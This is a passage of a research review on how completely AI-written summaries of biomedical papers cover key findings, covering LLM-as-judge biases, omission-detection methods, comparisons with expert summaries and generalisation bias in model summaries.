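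In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) also found that BERTScore performed best, this time in a pilot study on health records. Six small open models summarised 30 patient records of roughly 1,500 to 4,200 words for radiologists about to read an abdominal scan, and experts scored the 180 summaries from 1 to 5. BERTScore's rank correlation with the experts' completeness ratings was 0.53, against about 0.40 for the ROUGE scores. It correlated with the experts slightly better than the AI judge did on relevance (0.61 against 0.59) and clearly better on coherence (0.41 against 0.22). Its lead on completeness is uncertain because the paper prints identical figures for completeness and redundancy in that comparison, which looks like a copying error.

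BERTScore may not beat AI judges in general. The judge was a compressed version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model far weaker than the leading models of 2026. BERTScore also used a reference that doctors had written for each record with the radiologist's needs in mind, and someone summarising a new paper has no such reference.

More worryingly, the study found that AI judges scored completeness more generously than experts did. Experts gave the summaries by one model, Qwen3-32B, an average of 3.9 for completeness, while Mistral Small gave them 4.2 and a smaller Qwen model gave them 4.8. The judges also mixed up the qualities they were scoring. One lowered a summary's grammar score because the summary described a patient as seriously ill without support from the record.

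The largest recent test used biomedical papers, but only their abstracts. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues (2026) ran 62 methods on 1,000 abstracts from 20 journals and compared the output with highlights written by each paper's authors. The methods ranged from word counting to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model ranked first. The ranking reflects how closely each method's output resembled the highlights. Because the methods were given only abstracts, it doesn't show whether they can find a harm reported in a table of the full article. Nine of the ten authors are employees of Delta4, a company in Vienna, and the tenth is a co-founder and shareholder. None of the tested methods is a Delta4 product, so the connection gives no obvious reason to favour one.

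Eight blinded experts then rated summaries of 20 of the articles for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, but not completeness. On relevance, the closest of these to completeness, the two Mistral models scored about 4.1 out of 5, while two older systems scored 1.5 and 1.4. This agrees with the automatic ranking, but it's an easy test because the experts saw only two methods from the top of the ranking and two from the bottom. Their ratings can't confirm the order of the many good models in between.

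The same limitation applies to an impressive result for AI judges. Baumgärtel and colleagues had a panel of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, score the same summaries, and took the median score. Its correlation with the experts' scores averaged 0.87, compared with 0.82 between a single expert and the average of the other experts. But the panel's score for one quality correlated almost as strongly with the experts' scores for the other qualities, at 0.85, so the panel was in effect giving each summary one mark for overall quality.

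Part of this may come from the choice of systems. When two systems do well on nearly every quality and two do badly, scores for different qualities rise and fall together. The researchers point out that agreement was much lower among summaries by the same model. A study of omissions needs that kind of comparison, between two well-written summaries of which only one mentions the kidney injuries.

### What else changes a judge's verdict

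Labels and style can also influence an AI judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) describe one form of this, which they call *rationalisation bias*, in which the judge reaches a verdict because of an irrelevant cue and then gives reasons that seem to come from the text. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on short general documents, mostly using pairs of summaries that paraphrased the same content. They varied only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or an older extractive program.

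In one experiment, AI judges chose between summaries with swapped labels, then saw the correct labels. They changed their verdicts in 75% to 85% of cases, although the summaries had not changed. In another, researchers padded one summary with redundant text, which shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Confident phrasing had a similar effect. Padding is a particular danger when judges rate completeness, because they can easily mistake a longer text for a more detailed one.

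Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding increased the shift towards padded summaries to between 9 and 14 points. It helped to make the judge first write notes with quotations for each criterion, and then score from those notes alone. Padding then shifted the verdicts by at most 2 points, and the judges changed their verdicts after the labels were corrected in only 5% to 22% of cases. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and much larger models may be less easily swayed. Still, hiding who wrote each summary is easy, and it makes as much sense for an AI judge as for a human expert.

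### Why an absence is harder to find than an error

Omissions are harder for an AI judge to find than false claims, as they are for a human grader. The judge can check a false claim against the relevant part of the article, but if the summary omits kidney injuries that the article reports, no sentence in the summary leads the judge to look for them. Instructing the judge to report anything missing doesn't solve this problem.

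Language models may also miss omissions because of attention, the calculation that links each token to other tokens in the input. A deleted passage leaves no tokens to link to. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models saw a document and an edited copy side by side. The models were good at spotting insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Much of the loss disappeared when the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed text. Markers can't help a real grader, because placing them requires already knowing where the omissions are.

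Fox and colleagues tested how well AI judges detect missing content in the work of AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's note from the transcript of a consultation. They made 293 pairs of notes in which one note was complete and the other lacked a single fact, and 202 pairs in which the second note had an added or altered fact. They tried eight judge designs, all using one GPT-family model without extended reasoning. The designs differed in whether the judge looked for omissions as well as errors, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times.

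The main measure is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. In practice, a grader sees only one note, so the table also shows how often each judge flagged a problem in notes shown on their own.

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly: missing fact | Pairs ranked correctly: added or altered fact | Alarms on notes with a missing fact | Alarms on complete notes |
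|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for errors, yes or no, asked once | 0.50 | 0.88 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Looks for errors and omissions, yes or no, asked once | 0.54 | 0.79 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Looks for errors and omissions, score out of 10, asked eight times | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each separately | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks the facts in one long answer, with extended reasoning | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

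The first three rows show ordinary judges. Telling the judge to look for omissions made it more likely to report them in every note, including the complete ones, without making it much better at telling complete and incomplete notes apart. Neither rewording the instructions nor using software to rewrite them automatically produced a usable detector at the same settings. G-Eval ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly.

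A Gemini judge showed the same gap between omissions and errors, although one version caught about 20% of the incomplete notes with few false alarms. How badly a judge does on a single text therefore depends on the model. Doctors may not have this gap, since in another study the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

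### Listing the facts before judging

The methods in the last two rows of the table detect omissions by checking whether the note contains each important fact. In the first, a model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 for each consultation. A second step drops doubtful facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks the note for each fact separately, and the system raises an alarm if any critical fact is missing. In the second method, the software that rewrote instructions produced a single prompt telling the judge to both list the facts and check for them, but this prompt worked only when the model could reason at length.

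The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs that the researchers had held back, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 63%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. With extended reasoning, the ordinary judge reached 67% without the list and 70% with it. Newer models that reason by default should therefore do better than the first rows of the table suggest, but reasoning alone may not close the gap.

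A summary can have a high coverage score and still lack a fact that would change a prescription. The complete notes had an average coverage of 0.953 and the incomplete ones 0.929, since one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the score. When the researchers flagged only notes with low coverage scores, they caught 7.6% of the incomplete ones. When they used the same verdicts to flag any note judged to be missing a critical fact, they caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

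The test may favour the methods that did best on it, because Fox and colleagues built their pairs by listing the facts in each transcript, which is also how those methods work. They reply that a cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts, ranked the pairs about as well. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the fact-by-fact system and the ordinary judge gave conflicting verdicts, without revealing which verdict came from which, and the physician agreed with the fact-by-fact system every time. This is helpful evidence, but the physician is one of the paper's authors, and no outside clinician has confirmed that the deleted facts belonged in the notes. The lead author works for Composo, a company that makes AI judges, but Composo's own production judge did badly on omissions, at 0.52, so the main finding does little to promote that product.

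Results were less clear-cut on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The fact-by-fact system flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22% of those in which reviewers had confirmed no fault. The system that gives a single long answer flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Real notes are incomplete in many small ways, so a threshold that works on artificial pairs has to be reset for real notes.

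### Learning what matters from doctors' summaries

A list of facts doesn't show which ones matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tried to learn this from what doctors had chosen to include in past summaries. They used 5,000 hospital admissions, each with all its notes and a doctor's summary of the stay. A language model labelled each sentence in the notes by whether its content appeared in the summary, and they trained a smaller model to predict those labels.

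For a new admission, the trained model ranks all the sentences by how likely a doctor is to include them. An AI judge checks only the top 100 against the AI-written summary, and the system flags any that are missing as possible omissions. The competing system works the same way, except that GPT-5-mini decides which sentences are important.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from each system for 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which system had produced each candidate. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary for OmitEHR and 3.3 for the system that relied on GPT-5-mini. When both clinicians had to agree, the averages fell to 2.8 and 0.7, so the number of confirmed omissions depends heavily on who is judging.

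These figures measure the share of flagged omissions that the clinicians confirmed. They don't measure the share of all omissions that either system found, because the clinicians would have had to read every record in full, at about 580 sentences each. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation with each candidate omission, and there were no decoys to test how readily they agreed with it. OmitEHR's advantage may be smaller against a stronger judge than GPT-5-mini. Even so, in 24 of the 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed.

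### From patient records to research papers

Neither study used research articles, but the advantage of checking facts one at a time probably applies to them too, since it depends on how the judge works and not on the subject of the text. One weakness of these methods may matter less for summaries of papers. Almost all of the methods failed when a fact was missing from its proper place in a note but still appeared under another heading. In a short summary of a paper, a key point counts as covered wherever it appears. When the researchers had removed facts completely, the method that used a single long answer flagged 53% of notes, compared with 37% overall.

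Deciding which facts a summary should include is a much bigger problem with papers than with doctors' notes. A doctor's note should keep most of the important facts from a consultation, but a one-page summary of a paper has to leave out nearly everything. The cruder method in the scribe study listed about 62 facts for each consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note contains them all. A full article would produce a far longer list. Researchers also can't simply leave a model to pick out the important facts. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same facts, their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.18. In a later run with a written rubric and a different pair of models, kappa was 0.66.

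Millions of papers come with an abstract that could serve as training data for Lin and colleagues' approach of learning from past summaries. But a model trained on abstracts would learn to treat what they tend to omit, including harms, as unimportant. It would then rank the kidney injuries low and never check for them. OmitEHR also works on sentences, whereas many papers would report the injuries in a table.

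For research papers, it is safer to keep the experts' list of key points and have software look for each one in the summary. A person should recheck the points the software marks as missing and a sample of those it marks as present. This saves time on matching, but experts still need hours to make the list.

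## How complete AI summaries are beside summaries by experts

Experts who compare AI and human summaries of biomedical literature mostly find the human ones a little more complete, or find no clear difference. One recent comparison favoured the AI. The studies are small, and most tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they give only a rough idea of how the best models of December 2026 would do.

### Early results with GPT-3

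Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in November 2022. They gave it the abstracts of 100 randomised trials published after that date, so they could not have been in its training data, and asked for a technical and a plain-language summary of each. Three graders with medical training thought most summaries contained the trial's key result. The faults they marked were mostly minor, and more were omissions than errors.

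This part of the study had no human summaries for comparison, but a second part used 50 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in them. For each review, GPT-3 summarised the abstracts of the underlying studies and then combined its summaries into a conclusion, which three other medical experts compared with the reviewers' conclusion. Most of GPT-3's conclusions followed from the material it had, but fewer than half agreed with the reviewers, who were less inclined to say that a treatment worked. The comparison was uneven because Cochrane's reviewers work from whole studies, while GPT-3 wrote its conclusions from summaries of abstracts and could not include any caveat that those summaries had left out.

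### Ten headache specialists against three models

By early 2025 the models were far better. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them, Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, with ten practising specialists from academic headache centres in the United States and Canada. The specialists had an average of 22 years' experience. Each answered a different clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with references, and the models answered the same questions. For the models' answers, software searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and the models picked out the relevant abstracts, summarized each one and combined the results.

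Each specialist then graded, blind, all four summaries for each of five questions that other people had answered. This produced 50 scores for each kind of writer, spread over ten summaries. For completeness, graders started from 10 and took off a point for each incomplete statement and each missing important concept or key reference. This is more systematic than a holistic rating, but the graders had no shared list of key points, so they took off a point for a missing concept only if they noticed it was missing.

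The confidence intervals in this table follow from the averages and variances that Lozano and colleagues publish.

| Writer | Average completeness, out of 10 | Specialists' lead | 95% confidence interval for the lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache specialists | 8.86 | – | – | – |
| Sonnet | 8.40 | 0.46 | −0.14 to 1.06 | 0.130 |
| GPT-4o | 8.26 | 0.60 | 0.08 to 1.12 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 to 1.57 | below 0.001 |

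The specialists' lead was statistically significant over GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 but not over Sonnet. The p-value for Sonnet means that if Sonnet and the specialists were equally complete on average, a study like this one would still show a gap at least as large about 13% of the time. The gap could therefore be due to chance or to a real difference, so the result doesn't show that they were equally complete.

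The confidence interval is more informative, ranging from a slight lead for Sonnet to a lead of more than one point for the specialists. One point means one more flaw in every summary. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 170 scores for each kind of writer instead of 50.

GPT-4o scored significantly below the specialists and Sonnet did not, but GPT-4o's average was only 0.14 below Sonnet's, which is far too little to tell the two models apart. The results therefore don't show that Sonnet has caught up with the specialists and GPT-4o has not.

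To show that two kinds of summary are equally complete, researchers have to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, perhaps half a point, and then collect enough scores for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that margin. Sonnet's interval extends to 1.06, about twice that margin, so this study falls far short of showing equal completeness. The intervals are also approximate, because the calculation treats all 50 scores as independent even though five graders scored each summary and one bad summary could lower five scores at once. But a test that compared each grader's scores for the same question might have been more sensitive.

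GPT-4o's total score also makes it look closer to the specialists than it was at including important concepts and references. The specialists lost an average of 0.30 points for missing concepts and 0.22 for missing references, less than any of the models on both counts. They lost 1.14 points in all, so if the deductions simply add up, they lost the other 0.62 for incomplete statements. GPT-4o lost only 0.42 for incomplete statements, the least of the four, which leaves 1.32 points lost for missing concepts and references, against 0.52 for the specialists.

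Some of the gap may have arisen because the models saw only abstracts, while the specialists could read whole papers and draw on what they had learned from patients. One grader recognised a human summary partly because it took ideas from the body of the papers. The specialists also knew that colleagues would judge their work, so they were probably more careful than a busy doctor writing a summary for a ward meeting. In the models' favour, a headache specialist had helped to tune their instructions, which asked for details such as doses.

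Graders preferred the specialists' summaries more clearly than the completeness scores would suggest. They ranked the human summary first in 26 of 50 cases and scored it 8.14 for usefulness, compared with 7.34 for Sonnet's (p = 0.057). But the blinding was imperfect, since graders identified the human summary 64% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Still, one grader who correctly identified the specialist's summary thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

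### Models from 2026 on other kinds of text

Liu and colleagues ran the five newest models in these comparisons, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, between March and May 2026. To choose their crowd workers, they first had people with doctorates in relevant fields score 20 sample documents each, then accepted only the 167 of 787 applicants whose scores closely followed the experts'.

SciNews, the closest of the five collections to biomedical literature, pairs research papers from different sciences with news articles about them. The models read each whole paper and wrote a summary for the public. The table shows how many points higher the human summaries scored than the average of the five models, on a scale of 1 to 5, for 24 documents from each collection. Negative numbers mean the models scored higher.

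| Source documents | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (SciNews) | +0.34 | +0.37 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Chinese novels | +0.40 | +0.34 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Sets of news articles | +0.38 | +0.32 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Recorded conference talks | +0.35 | +0.29 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| European Union laws | +0.45 | +0.38 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Informativeness is the closest of these qualities to completeness, and human summaries lead on it by a similar margin even across very different texts. Length doesn't explain the lead, because the human summaries were shorter than the models' in all five collections. The lead also doesn't seem to depend on the models having seen the published summaries in training. When Liu and colleagues paid people to write new summaries without AI, allowing up to two hours for each, the lead in informativeness grew in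 every collection and reached 0.43 for research papers.

The most worrying result for full-length articles is that the lead of human-written summaries over AI summaries grew with the length of the paper. Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three equal groups by length and had AI judges score the summaries, excluding each model's scores for its own summaries. The human-written summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 for the shortest papers, 0.29 for the middle group and 0.54 for the longest. The exact figures are uncertain because AI judges often miss single omissions, but that weakness alone would not make the lead three times as large for the longest papers.

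Better instructions helped the models only slightly. With the standard prompt, the human summary won 71% of comparisons on informativeness. When the researchers told the models to list the three to five most important claims before writing, that share fell to 66%. When they had the models check their own drafts for omitted claims and other faults, then revise them, it was 69%.

Science journalists often add background that isn't in the research paper, and a crowd worker may well find the result more informative, but a coverage score would give no credit for the added material. When Liu and colleagues used software to check the summaries' claims against the paper alone, the human summaries scored 0.69 and the models' scored 0.72 to 0.75, although crowd workers had rated the human ones more faithful. The human summaries' lead of 0.34 may therefore exaggerate how much more of the paper's own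 content they contained.

### A comparison that favoured the AI

The clearest result in AI's favor comes from family medicine. *American Family Physician*, a journal for general practitioners, publishes short summaries of new research called Patient-Oriented Evidence that Matters (POEMs). *Large Language Model versus Clinician Written Summaries of Research Papers* (Guthmann, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 POEMs with matching summaries by Microsoft Copilot, running a GPT-4o-class model. The prompt asked for a summary in the style of a POEM, and two trained raters scored each text on 13 items.

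Copilot's summaries averaged 12.1 out of 13 and the POEMs averaged 10.6. The difference of 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.0) is unlikely to be due to chance. The raters also found errors in fewer of Copilot's summaries (2 of 24, against 9 of 24 POEMs) and preferred Copilot's summaries overall. The lengths were similar, at 328 words for Copilot and 353 for the POEMs.

These results contradict the idea that experts always write more complete summaries, but they depend heavily on the 13 items. The POEMs lost points most often for contextual background and limitations. Leaving out limitations is a fault in a summary of research, but leaving out background may be deliberate, since a family doctor already knows why high blood pressure matters. Each item is worth one point, however serious its omission. The POEMs were no shorter than the AI summaries, so they presumably included other material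 that earns fewer points.

As with reporting checklists, a summary can earn credit for discussing limitations and still leave out the one that would change a doctor's decision. The study's abstract does not mention whether Copilot's summaries were based on the full papers, or whether the raters knew which summaries were Copilot's. If they knew, their preference for Copilot would be weaker evidence than the item scores, because their opinion of AI could more easily affect an overall preference.

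### Full papers with masked graders

*Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the ideal test. The researchers chose 15 highly cited biomedical articles of up to 15 pages. A professor of public health and a dentist who had recently finished a master's degree in the subject wrote a short annotation of each. Colleagues produced three more sets of annotations with ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in September 2025. They gave the two older models the text of each article without its tables and figures. ChatGPT's annotations averaged 113 words and the human ones 90.

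Two epidemiologists who specialise in reviewing evidence then rated all 75 annotations without knowing the source of each. They scored how completely each annotation covered the main points, from 1 (little relevant information) to 7 (all the relevant information about the article's main purpose).

| | First epidemiologist: ChatGPT | First epidemiologist: human | Second epidemiologist: ChatGPT | Second epidemiologist: human |
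|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for main points (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Annotations scoring 6 or 7 | 67% | 60% | 42% | 47% |
| Annotations scoring 1 to 3 | 11% | 3% | 22% | 7% |
| Annotations with at least one error | 36% | 17% | 64% | 27% |

The averages and percentages come from the published counts. ChatGPT and the human writers did about equally well on typical annotations, but ChatGPT produced more very poor ones. In one of these, GPT-5 described a paper about human papillomavirus instead of the assigned paper about jaw disorders. Averages understate such a failure, because a reader who relied on that annotation would have learned nothing about the article.

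As with Sonnet, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that ChatGPT and the human writers did equally well. Colder Carras and colleagues compared the odds of a better main-points score for human and AI annotations. For the first epidemiologist, the odds ratio was 0.96, close to no difference, but the confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 7.71. The odds for a human annotation could therefore have been anywhere from about an eighth of ChatGPT's to nearly eight times as high. For the second epidemiologist, the ratio was 1.64 in the human writers' favour, with an interval from 0.67 to 4.06.

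The masking also had problems. The first epidemiologist had produced the GPT-5 annotations himself. The second guessed the source correctly for 71 of the 75 texts, so his ratings were hardly blind. The choice of articles may also have helped ChatGPT. They were among the most cited in their fields, and the models' training data probably included them or discussions of them. A new trial report would be a harder test. Several of the articles were reviews or guidelines, whose authors state their main message plainly, and none of the annotations required finding an important result in a table of adverse events.

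The published ratings combine all three versions of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether GPT-5 captured more of the main points than GPT-3.5. That comparison would have been the most direct evidence on whether the gap is closing.

### News briefs at *Science*

Science writers have judged AI summaries much less favourably. In *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, Eisenstadt (2025) reports on a test by SciPak, the press team of *Science* and its sister journals. The team sends reporters briefs of 250 to 350 words about new papers, and wanted to know whether ChatGPT Plus could write them in the same style. It concluded that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

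Eisenstadt, who led the test, described it in a podcast interview, Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. Over about a year, the team ran around 64 papers through ChatGPT with three prompts, one of which described the structure of the team's own briefs. The models were of the GPT-4 generation and did not reason at length before answering. The writers scored whether each summary was compelling and whether it could go out alongside their own work, but did not score completeness separately. The average scores were between two and three out of five.

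However, the writers found that ChatGPT could restate a paper but did not explain how it fitted into earlier research. Eisenstadt gave another example in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025). When the team asked for one brief about two related papers, ChatGPT wrote about only one. It did better on review articles, and she suggests this was because review authors have already interpreted the research.

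The test was not blinded, and each AI brief was graded by the person who had written the human version. This is an obvious source of bias, especially in a test of whether a machine could do the grader's job. Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that the writers were too busy for a blinded design, and that she wanted graders who already knew the paper and would notice if a summary left out the sample size or that the experiment was in mice. That is a strong reason to have graders read the paper, but a second writer could have read it and then graded both briefs without knowing which was which.

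In the other two studies, AI summaries gave more background than human ones, which seems to conflict with the press team's complaint about missing context. Copilot did better than the POEMs on that item, and Colder Carras and colleagues found that 73% to 80% of ChatGPT's annotations discussed both an article's quality and its place in the literature, compared with 10% to 27% of the human annotations. But their rule gave credit for such a discussion even if it was wrong or irrelevant. In six of its 15 annotations, GPT-5 warned of "selection bias" where the right term was publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some results and not others. The press team wanted accurate context of the kind a reporter would need, so a model that reliably added a sentence of context could earn credit under Colder Carras and colleagues' rule and still not meet the press team's standard.

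### Whether the gap has closed

The studies side by side show how little they have in common:

| Study | What the models read | Models | Graders | Blinding | Result for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaib and colleagues | Abstracts of 100 trials, and of the studies in 50 reviews | GPT-3 (2022) | Three medically trained people for each part | No; human conclusions served as the standard for the reviews | Most trial summaries had the key result; under half of the conclusions agreed with the reviewers' |
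| Lozano and colleagues | PubMed abstracts, several for each question | Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (early 2025) | Ten headache specialists | Yes, but they spotted the human text 64% of the time | Specialists 8.86 out of 10; models 8.40, 8.26 and 7.86 |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole documents, including research papers | Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (spring 2026) | Crowd workers screened against experts | Yes | Human lead of 0.34 on a 1-to-5 scale for informativeness on research papers |
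| Guthmann and colleagues | 24 research papers (abstract or full text unspecified) | Copilot, GPT-4o class | Two trained raters | Unspecified in the abstract | Copilot 12.1 out of 13; clinicians 10.6 |
| Colder Carras and colleagues | Full text of 15 articles | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5 (2025) | Two epidemiologists | Yes, but one guessed 71 of 75 sources | No clear difference in main points |
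| Eisenstadt | About 64 papers | ChatGPT Plus, GPT-4 generation | Writers of the human briefs | No | No separate score; 2 to 3 out of 5 for suitability |

In the table, a GPT-4o-class model outscored clinicians in one study, while models released more than a year after GPT-4o trailed human writers in another. The choice of human writers and scoring method evidently affects the result at least as much as the model's age. Specialists who know their colleagues will grade them set a higher standard than a journal's regular summaries do, and scoring against a list of general items favors writers who include a sentence on everything.

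Where human writers were ahead, their lead was modest. The gap between specialists and Sonnet was about 5% of the range of Lozano and colleagues' scale. For research papers in Liu and colleagues' test, the gap was between 8% and 9%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because graders use scales differently and seldom give the lowest scores. A small average gap can also hide a few serious omissions.

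None of these studies tested a model from the second half of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1. Such models can read tables and figures, which should help them most with content that abstracts leave out. But the models that Liu and colleagues tested could also take in whole papers, and they fell furthest behind on the longest ones, so access to the full text may not have closed the gap.

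## What AI summaries of papers leave out

The best-documented omissions in AI summaries are the qualifiers that limit a finding, such as the age group in which a drug worked. There is less evidence about other kinds of omission, and for some there are only examples. The table illustrates seven kinds with the invented heart-failure trial.

| Kind of omission | What a summary of the heart-failure trial might lack | Evidence about AI summaries |
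|---|---|---|
| Scope and qualifiers | The drug helped only patients under 75 | Rates from thousands of summaries, mostly of abstracts |
| Effect sizes and uncertainty | Admissions fell from 12% to 8% | Examples only |
| Null or contradictory results | Death rates were similar in both groups | Examples only |
| Harms | Kidney injury in 5% of patients on the drug | Plausible, but no rate for full papers |
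| Procedural detail | Patients with weak kidneys took half the usual dose | One study of answers about 24 full papers |
| Limitations | No follow-up beyond one year | The same study |
| Content found only in tables and figures | The kidney injuries again, if only the adverse-events table reports them | A handful of related cases in the same study |

### Scope and qualifiers

A trial tests a treatment on particular patients, at a particular dose and for a limited time. A summary can drop those limits with a small change in wording. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective".

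That example comes from the largest test of lost qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts and 600 summarised full-length medical articles. They called a conclusion *generalised* if it described a result as true of a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", put a past result into the present tense, or recommended a course of action. They said a summary *overgeneralised* if it contained such a conclusion and the original text did not.

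One of the abstracts described a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Its conclusion was that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, generated a summary that described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in these patients. That description leaves out the doses, the comparison with placebo, the time limit and the lack of effect on body mass index, and "safe" goes beyond the original conclusion.

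The next table shows what percentage of the summaries of the 100 medical journal abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
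| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Warning the models against inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. The odds rose for five of the six models tested both with and without the warning.

Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the abstracts and any of the three Claude versions. That seems to understate the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalised twice as often as the medical abstracts did. It broadened 22 of them and narrowed only 2. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

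All of these models date from March 2025 or earlier, so none is current. But ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 generalised more than any of the older models, so later models may still have this problem.

The results for full-length articles were similar. Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 clinical studies from four leading medical journals. They compared the output with summaries of the same studies in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio ranged from about 2 for a batch of GPT-4 Turbo summaries to about 29 for a batch from DeepSeek. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. When an outcome is common, odds ratios make the gap look larger than a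 comparison of percentages would.

The rates do not show how often a summary loses a key point. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result" in significantly more of a type of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. This counts as a shift to a broader claim, but few readers would miss anything. The measure can also overlook a serious omission. "The drug reduced admissions in this trial" would count as a restricted conclusion because it is in the past tense, even though it omits that only patients under 75 benefited.

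More fundamentally, abstracts are a questionable standard. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the original conclusions were justified, so a model that repeats an abstract's exaggeration does well in their test, and one that corrects it is counted as having narrowed the claim. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, so a model could hardly overgeneralise those by this definition. Medical abstracts also leave out information they should report. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an analysis in which 463 abstracts from five leading journals followed the CONSORT reporting guidelines only 67% of the time.

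Peters and Chin-Yee reply that someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the text claims. This is reasonable, and the comparison with *Journal Watch* strengthens their case because experts summarised the same articles without significantly broadening their claims. Still, part of the gap between the experts and the models may come from style, since leading medical journals prefer the past tense for results and nobody had told the models to use it.

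### Numbers, null results and harms

Summaries can also describe an effect without giving its size. One abstract in the same collection reported that climate disinformation had "strong detrimental effects" on people's beliefs, feelings, behaviour and ability to recognise disinformation, with effect sizes from −0.14 to −0.33. ChatGPT-4's summary sentence said that disinformation "significantly undermines" all four, but gave no numbers. Someone who reads only that sentence can't judge whether the effects are strong, as a reader of the abstract could. Peters and Chin-Yee did not count missing numbers or confidence intervals, so this example doesn't show how common such omissions are.

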